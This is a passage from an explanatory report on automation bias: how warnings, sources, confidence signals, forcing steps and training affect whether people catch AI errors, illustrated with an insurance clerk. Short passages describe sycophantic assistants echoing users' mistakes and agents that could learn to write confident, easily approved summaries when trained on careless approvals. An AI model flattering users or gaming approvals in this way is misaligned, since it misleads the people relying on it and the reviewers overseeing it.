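| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what an organisation would want. The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

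Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a reason to doubt the answers. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers.

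Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the links unopened and about 20% when there were no links. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but participants who opened them still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

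Links can also reassure people who don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7 if the answer had sources and 4.92 if it had none. Some wrote that they found an answer more credible just because it had sources. The presence of sources would be a poor guide to accuracy if an assistant cited pages that don't support its claims.

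Showing sources without an explanation led people to accept the fewest errors, but it isn't the best choice for every organisation because people also rejected more correct answers than when they saw both sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, they would get more answers right with both unless the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. With an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, showing sources alone instead of both would prevent about 17 accepted errors per 10,000 answers but cause people to reject about 637 more correct answers. An insurer should show sources alone only if a wrong letter costs it at least 37 times as much as a rejected correct answer. This could be true if a clerk who rejects an answer asks a coverage specialist, but not if the clerk writes to the customer with the opposite answer.

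People read far more of the evidence when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict had two evidence documents beside it, one click away, and participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

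Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether the explanation gave reasons for the verdict or for the system's uncertainty. But they reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence, from 83% in the group without an explanation to 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. An explanation that summarises the evidence may save time, but people who read only the summary can't tell whether it is accurate.

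The 37-percentage-point gap between right and wrong verdicts is much larger than anything in Kim's experiment, but factors other than the position of the evidence could also explain the difference. Warren's participants could ask for more research, whereas Kim's had to choose one of two answers. The instructions also described the evidence as reasonably reliable. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

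Showing the clause on the screen lets the insurance clerk check an answer faster, since much of the 20 minutes a check takes him may be spent finding the right page. But the insurer has to show the right clause. In the flooded basement case, the assistant cited the storm section, which exists and does cover storm damage. Displaying only that section would have made the wrong answer look better supported. The screen would also need to show the exclusions, including any the assistant had overlooked.

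### Confidence signals

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. Readers normally don't see them. To measure how much of this information reaches readers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recorded three language models' confidence in their answers, then had people read the models' explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

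The study compared the models' confidence with people's confidence using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who had read the explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

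Steyvers and colleagues found that people gave much lower ratings to answers that opened with "I am not sure" than to those that opened with "I am sure". The researchers had varied this wording independently of the models' confidence. To simulate a system that expressed doubt only when it had reason to, they kept only the ratings for answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the models' usual explanations did.

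But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An insurance clerk who can look at the policy is in a better position, although the lay people in Villavicencio's medical experiment could search the web and still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

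Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old, but more recent work points to a similar limit. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews a range of methods and models and finds that AUC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A model's confidence scores may correctly reflect a 25% error rate without reliably showing which answers are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% would also mean losing more than half of the correct ones.

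### Why a signal can help where a warning does not

Even an imperfect signal can direct a clerk's limited time to the answers that need it. Suppose the insurer's assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and the screen shows a red light on 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. All other answers get a green light. This invented signal has an AUC of 0.75, about the same as the models in Steyvers's experiments. Out of 10,000 answers, the result would be:

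| Signal | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 140 | 1,960 | 6.7% |
| Green | 60 | 7,840 | 0.8% |

A clerk who checked only the red answers would check 2,100 answers, including 140 of the 200 wrong ones. If a general warning led him to check 2,100 answers at random instead, he would expect only 42 of them to be wrong.

On the earlier figures, checking a red answer is worth £5.33 to the clerk and checking a green one about 61p, but a 20-minute check costs £8, so he would skip both. If having the clause on the screen cut the check to ten minutes, or £4, he would check the red answers and skip the green ones. Neither the signal nor the source would achieve this alone. A general warning could get him to do an £8 check only by convincing him that the assistant is wrong at least 10% of the time, and then he would check every answer.

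*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of such a signal, a trial with 72 physicians. Like those in an earlier trial by Qazi, the physicians all had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both based on the average assessment of three other language models from different families.

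Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. The score measures the quality of reasoning and does not directly show what share of errors physicians caught.

The trial also does not show that the traffic light produced the improvement. The physicians who saw it also saw the benchmark figure, which applied equally to every case and may have made them more careful throughout. Separating the two effects would have required one group that saw only the benchmark figure and another that saw only the traffic light's case-by-case rating. The traffic light is the more likely cause, given how little general warnings have achieved elsewhere, but an accuracy figure is more informative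 than a warning that mistakes are possible.

The errors may also have been easier to detect than real ones because the researchers inserted them. Three other models that could solve the case would tend to disagree with the altered recommendation, but when a model makes a mistake on its own, other models may make the same one. For example, if an insurer's policy has an unusual amendment that none of the models can access, all of them could agree on the wrong answer and give it a green light.

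### When the signal is wrong

People may follow a confidence signal even if it is useless. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the system displayed its certainty as a percentage. The researchers had balanced high and low percentages across right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage didn't indicate which verdicts were right. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, even though most people were also reading the evidence.

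A green light on a wrong answer is the more dangerous mistake, because the clerk may skip checking an answer he would otherwise have doubted. The clerks in the first worked example stopped 28.8% of errors without any signal. If they instead checked every red answer and no green ones, and handled each check as well as before, a signal that marked 70% of wrong answers red would raise that share to 50.4%, while one that marked only 30% red would lower it to 21.6%. If clerks come to rely on the light completely, it helps the insurer only if it flags a larger share of errors than the clerks were already checking.

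A red light on a correct answer does less harm each time but happens far more often. In the example, 14 out of every 15 red lights would be false alarms. A clerk who checks a dozen red answers and finds nothing wrong may start to ignore the colour. The insurer can reduce false alarms by making the signal less sensitive, but then it will miss more errors. It has to set the sensitivity according to how many checks its clerks have time for. It also has to test the signal on questions from its own work, because a signal that performs well on medical cases may do badly on policy exclusions.

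### How an organisation can undo its own warning

Companies that put disclaimers under their chatbots usually advertise those chatbots too. Blanchard and colleagues argue that advertising a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked, which undermines the disclaimer. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a series of cases over allegedly deceptive claims about AI. In one case, DoNotPay received a $193,000 penalty for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

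Such marketing could plausibly cancel out warnings, but there is little experimental evidence on the question. Spearing and colleagues had one group read a 169-word passage praising the accuracy and safeguards of AI before the misleading article. The passage increased neither their trust in AI nor their agreement with the article. However, reading a single passage in an online study is a poor approximation of seeing a long advertising campaign, or of working in a claims department where a manager repeatedly praises the new AI assistant.

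Providers can also drop the warnings. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that some chatbots now give medical answers without the disclaimers they used to include. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in the article, thinks dropping them makes people worry less about false advice and so use the products more. That is an interpretation of the companies' motives, and they may have had reasons other than competition for users.

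The measured decline in disclaimers depends on what counts as a disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found some form of disclaimer or advice to seek care in 99% of medical answers. This count includes telling someone with chest pain to see a doctor, which a chatbot can do without mentioning its own limits. An earlier study used a narrower definition and found disclaimers in only 11% to 13% of answers about hepatitis B.

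Disclaimer rates vary even more in answers about medical images. In a study of X-rays of children's hips, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses and Claude in 60.0%. In a study of questions about back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, the newer ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet nearly always included disclaimers when the question was text only, but never when it came with an image. The two studies used different questions, so they can't establish a trend, but the difference between them is in the direction O'Donnell describes.

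A disclaimer that appears on only some answers may mislead people, who could reasonably assume that answers without one are safer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that warnings and refusals depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the patient's complaint. A hospital that wants a consistent warning should therefore put it on its own screen instead of leaving it to the model.

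The name an organisation gives the system may matter too. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom worked for organisations that listed AI agents (software that can carry out tasks by itself) on their organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then ran an experiment and analysed the results for 813 of the managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone in a given field received the same documents, but the introduction attributed them to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

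Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference. Among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts, those who thought an AI employee had written the drafts did worse than those who thought an AI tool had. Their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged items that really were errors, was about 0.07 lower, a 16% drop from 0.44. They found roughly 30% of the errors, compared with 37%. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Labelling the drafts as a human employee's work did not produce a similar drop in accuracy.

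These managers were also more likely to request a second review (about 72% compared with 50%), even though an unnecessary request cost them part of their reward. This was often sensible, since on average they had missed well over half of the errors. How well it makes up for the weaker first review depends on how carefully the second person reads, and that person may miss the errors too if they assume the manager has already checked the document.

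The result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as settled. If the 23% share held in the experiment, fewer than 200 managers worked at organisations with AI agents on their charts, or about 60 for each of the three labels. Those organisations were also larger and more often in technology or finance, but Wiles and colleagues looked for the same pattern by company size, industry and managers' use of AI and did not find it, which makes those explanations less likely. Even so, an insurer can avoid the possible harm at almost no cost by calling its assistant a tool and naming the person who has to check its work.

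## Steps that users must take before acting

The clerk can ignore a warning, a source or a red light, so an insurer that wants a stronger control can have its software hold back the assistant's answer, or the letter based on it, until the clerk has completed a required step. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, or more simply a forcing step. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly.

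| Forcing step | What the clerk has to do | How he could comply without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Record whether the policy covers the damage before the assistant's answer appears | Enter a guess, then switch |
| Ask to see | Click a button to reveal the answer | Click it every time |
| Wait | Wait 30 seconds for the answer | Work on another letter |
| State the assumptions | Say what the answer takes for granted, such as where the water came in | Pick the first option listed |
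| Sign off | Confirm that he has checked the exclusions, or get a colleague's signature | Tick the box |
| Approve an action | Allow the software to send the letter or make a payment | Approve everything |

Recording an answer first gives the clerk something to compare with the assistant's. If he had read the file and put down "not covered" because the water came up through a drain, the assistant's answer would have differed from his, giving him a reason to check. Answering first also guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A button lets him work alone on letters he finds easy, and a delay gives him time to form a view, but neither requires him to form one.

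Stating assumptions comes too late to prevent anchoring, but it points the clerk to the facts the answer depends on. Bo and colleagues' implied answers also made readers do part of the reasoning by leaving them to draw the conclusion. A sign-off comes just before the letter goes out. Approvals matter most for AI agents, which pause for permission before certain actions.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

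*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied forcing steps to AI advice. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, ask to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient to remove.

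| | No AI | AI suggestion at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much better without AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

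Across all the meals, forcing steps made no real difference to accuracy, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. At those rates, a forcing step would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss is inferred from rounded figures and could partly be chance, but an organisation with an accurate assistant should check for it.

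The benefit also depended on the person. The stricter test required people to choose both the right ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing steps raised scores on this test from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, scores rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at the simpler task of spotting the right ingredient.

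Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave an average of 3.78 out of 5 if they saw suggestions immediately and 3.62 if they had a forcing step. That difference was not significant, but people found the forcing steps significantly more complex. A manager who lets staff choose the version they like best may therefore get the one that helps them least, but the study is weak evidence that staff would resent a forcing step.

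### Questions about an AI's plan

Many assistants now write a plan before drafting a document, so users can correct the approach early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing steps help people find faults in such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, including a summary of a news article and an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing step, that carried through to the draft.

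One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers counted as accurate if it identified the fault or correctly found none.

In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the group that answered both questions, the control group and the what-if group. The assumptions group also accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. On both measures, only the difference between those two groups was significant. The raw results therefore don't establish that either question works better than a plain click.

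The appendix contains a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for participants' traits, and its figures run the other way.

| Forcing step | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, but they can't be if both measure accuracy. Most likely, the model counted inaccurate feedback as accurate and accurate feedback as inaccurate. Swapping the two gives the same ranking as the raw results. This mistake would also explain why people did better on faulty plans according to the model but worse in the raw results. The paper doesn't mention such a mistake, so this is an inference.

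If the printed figures are correct, asking about assumptions made people much less accurate. If the coding is reversed, the question probably helped, but the evidence is mixed. One comparison of the assumptions question with no question gives a p-value of 0.002, and another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives 0.33. An insurer should test the question on its own staff before building it into the software they use.

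Participants rated answering both questions as significantly more helpful than answering either one alone, but answering both didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate.

### What a click can prove

Ghosh and colleagues did not mark answers to the assumptions question right or wrong, so participants could get past it with any answer. Participants still examined more steps of the plan than they had to, so many were probably doing more than clicking through. But they also knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, and a clerk on his fortieth letter of the day has less reason to take the question seriously.

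Software can require users to click but cannot make them exercise judgement, so a required step is better evidence of judgement when they need the relevant information to complete it correctly. Asking the clerk where the water came in, before showing him the assistant's answer, would have sent him back to the customer's description. He could still have guessed, but anyone who later compared a wrong reply with the file would have seen the error.

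An approval rate means little unless the organisation knows which answers were wrong. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of its answers, and so would a reviewer who rejects 2% at random.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians enter their findings, diagnosis and treatment into an electronic record, which a tool called AI Consult checks for mistakes. Clinicians therefore always record their own judgement before the AI responds, and the forcing step makes them look at what it flags. This mainly protects patients from the clinician's errors, whereas the insurance clerk needs protection from the assistant's errors, so the results apply only partly to the clerk.

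Clinicians using an early version of AI Consult had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a later version that runs in the background. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the record unchanged.

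Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. For clinicians without access, the tool ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, and several OpenAI employees co-authored it.

At first the pop-ups changed little. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could receive alerts. This was partly because the alerts were slow and did not always appear. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and concluded that it had to do more to get clinicians to act on them.

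The healthcare provider cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts to suit its clinics. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% among those without it. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing who had the tool, and they also found a larger reduction in most kinds of error.

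| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Because Penda improved the software and coached its staff at about the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed, though both probably mattered. Penda first showed alerts when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to reverse them, so it moved the check to when a clinician finished filling in a field. It also stopped the tool from showing red for minor gaps in a patient's history, because clinicians start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

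Clinicians with the tool also began making fewer of the mistakes that set off alerts. The share of their visits in which an early check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for clinicians without the tool. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study, so even coaching and comparisons with colleagues didn't work for everyone.

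Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the tool at Penda with 9,691 patients, this time without extra incentives to use it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant. The adjusted odds ratio favoured the tool (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so a modest benefit remains possible. The University of Birmingham titled its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which fits the experts' ratings better than the prescribing results, since correct antibiotic use did not differ significantly between the groups.

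The trial also measured how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An expert panel judged 91.8% of the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Of the 716 responses that the panel faulted, at least 484 involved following the advice fully or partly, because clinicians rejected it outright in only 232 cases. If clinicians had to acknowledge each alert, as in the earlier study, a log of clicks would record 1,000 acknowledgements but not these differences in how they responded.

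Clinicians also accept bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics in which an AI gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In Agweyu's trial, clinicians at least partly followed 77% of red alerts, most of which were sound. The 59% and 77% figures come from different samples of advice, but they suggest that clinicians were only moderately good at telling sound advice from harmful advice.

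### When the AI acts

A clerk who gets a wrong answer from an AI system still has to write the letter to the customer, which gives him a little time to notice the mistake. If he instead approves an agent's request to send the letter, the customer receives it within seconds. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents also produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users who face repeated approval prompts develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

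The paper doesn't give approval rates, but if an agent asked a claims clerk for 400 approvals a day and he had an hour to review them, he could spend nine seconds on each. If the insurer let the agent file documents and update addresses without asking, and only 20 requests remained, the clerk could spend three minutes on each. Removing most of the forcing steps may therefore make the rest more effective.

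Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, along with automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together. This makes related actions easier to compare, though a reviewer might overlook one bad payment in a long list of good ones. For consequential actions, they would have the user record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on. An organisation can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on agents.

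Approving an agent's plan is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed a coding agent would follow its plan. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment didn't test this risk, because every draft matched its plan.

Careless approvals could also make later agents harder to supervise. If a provider uses approvals as a sign of success in training, tired users who approve whatever reads well will teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as possible but unmeasured.

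### When a forcing step is worth the time

In Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, so preventing one took very roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time. That time also prevented other kinds of error. In the later randomised trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time needed may be much less.

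A forcing step also has a cost that doesn't show up in the time, which is that people may reject more right answers. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *L* the loss from an error, as before. Let *g* be the extra share of wrong answers that the step stops, *h* the extra share of right answers that it leads people to reject, *R* the cost of rejecting a right answer and *t* the cost of the time. The step is worthwhile when

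*e* × *g* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *e*) × *h* × *R*

This condition adds the cost of rejecting right answers to the earlier condition for when a check pays. Suppose the insurer's assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and a 30-second wait affects clerks as the forcing steps did in Buçinca's experiment. The wait then stops an extra 16% of errors but leads clerks to reject an extra 5% of right answers. It costs 20p at £24 an hour, and a clerk who rejects an answer asks a specialist, which costs £20. The wait and the extra rejections of right answers therefore cost an average of £1.18 per answer, so the step pays if an error costs more than about £370.

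A coverage letter that could cost the insurer £5,000 easily passes this test, while a letter confirming a change of address does not. But if clerks got used to the wait and it stopped only an extra 1% of errors, the step would be worth £1 on a coverage letter, which is less than it costs, assuming the other figures stayed the same.

The rates from a quiz about food may differ greatly from those in a claims department. The insurer can measure its own rates by requiring the forcing step for a random half of its clerks, as Penda did with its alerts, and having specialists review a sample of letters from both groups. It should first use the step for letters about exclusions or large sums and for payments it can't recover, and leave routine work uninterrupted.

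## Training and experience

A mandatory check can make clerks stop before they accept AI output, but they still have to know what to look for. Training is supposed to teach them this, and the AI literacy duty in EU law gives companies another reason to provide it. However, a course can improve one part of their checking without improving the others.

| What training might change | In the clerk's case | Likely effect |
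|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that AI makes mistakes | He learns that a fluent answer can be false | He doubts more answers, both right and wrong |
| Skill in finding errors | He learns how policies word their exclusions | He finds more errors, or finds them faster |
| Knowledge of where this system fails | He learns that this assistant often overlooks exclusions | He checks the answers most likely to be wrong |
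| Willingness to check on a busy day | He opens the policy with 30 letters still waiting | He uses what he knows under pressure |

Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to change what he does. Based on the earlier figures, a check is worthwhile for him only if it takes less than four minutes, so a course that taught him to find the right clause that quickly might be more effective.

A lesson can also make people feel better informed than other material does without making them noticeably warier. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who had role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because the control group's material also discussed AI's limits.

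A short workshop made middle-school pupils less willing to accept vague prompts and led them to ask more follow-up questions, according to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). But they were not clearly better overall than the control group at telling vague prompts from well-specified ones, so part of the change may have been general caution. Public education of this kind could also reach an insurer's customers, who do not attend its staff courses.

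### Trained physicians and planted errors

Training did not fully protect physicians from incorrect AI advice in a trial in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the trial's protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. The researchers gave 22 randomly chosen physicians access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and gave the other 22 access to the original recommendations.

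| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice, so they understate the damage where the advice was wrong. If both groups did equally well on the cases with unaltered advice, and all six cases were about equally hard, the physicians offered faulty advice chose the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where it was wrong. The physicians didn't have to follow the advice or even read it. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the averages probably include some physicians who never saw the errors.

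The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training had any effect. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points on the reasoning score, the course prevented almost half of the loss, but if they would have lost 14, it prevented none. Sánchez (2026) reads the trial the same way in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

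The comparison group received good AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI. Some of the 14-point difference may come from missing that help, and only the rest would be harm from being misled.

The course taught the physicians about AI errors in general and how to evaluate output. It could not have taught them where this system would fail, because the researchers chose the errors. The trial also did not test whether the physicians would be willing to check output on a busy day, because they had more than 12 minutes per case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of traffic-light signals, also recruited AI-trained physicians. The signals still improved their reasoning, so trained physicians could benefit from other help.

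Training may also focus too narrowly on AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A physician who generally judges advice poorly may need practice forming and defending a diagnosis more than a lecture on how language models work.

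### Learning to use the tool

Many courses teach people to get more out of AI, but that doesn't necessarily teach them to doubt it. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested one such lesson on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026). One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, with videos and documents showing effective ways to use the model.

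About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. The rest had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Dell'Acqua's team designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
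|---|---|---|---|
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The overview slightly but significantly improved work on the shoe tasks. On the brand task, the consultants who received it were right less often than those who had only GPT-4, although that gap was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). They also finished sooner, and this difference was significant. The overview may have made them more comfortable with GPT-4 and so less inclined to go back to the interviews. A single task can't establish that, and a newer model might solve the brand case easily.

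Graders who did not know the correct answer found the recommendations written with AI more persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager reviewing the work might therefore wrongly conclude that the training had succeeded. An insurer could make the same mistake if it judged its course by how polished its clerks' letters are.

The overview taught skill in using the tool and did not directly test any of the four changes in the table above. Some prompting lessons do cover errors, including the user's own. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes a study in which 60 people ranked items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson on prompting. Some of the lessons covered sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what the user seems to think. Participants' mistakes carried over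 into the assistant's advice and made both the advice and the final rankings worse. After the lessons, the assistant copied fewer wrong rankings, but the errors still spread.

A clerk may record his own answer before consulting the AI assistant, as a forcing step might require. If he then asks the assistant to confirm that a storm caused the damage, its agreement may only reflect his own view. He would learn more by giving it the customer's description without his conclusion.

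### Professional experience

Job experience helps people resist wrong advice but does not fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

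| Radiologists | Correct rating with a right suggestion | Correct rating with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

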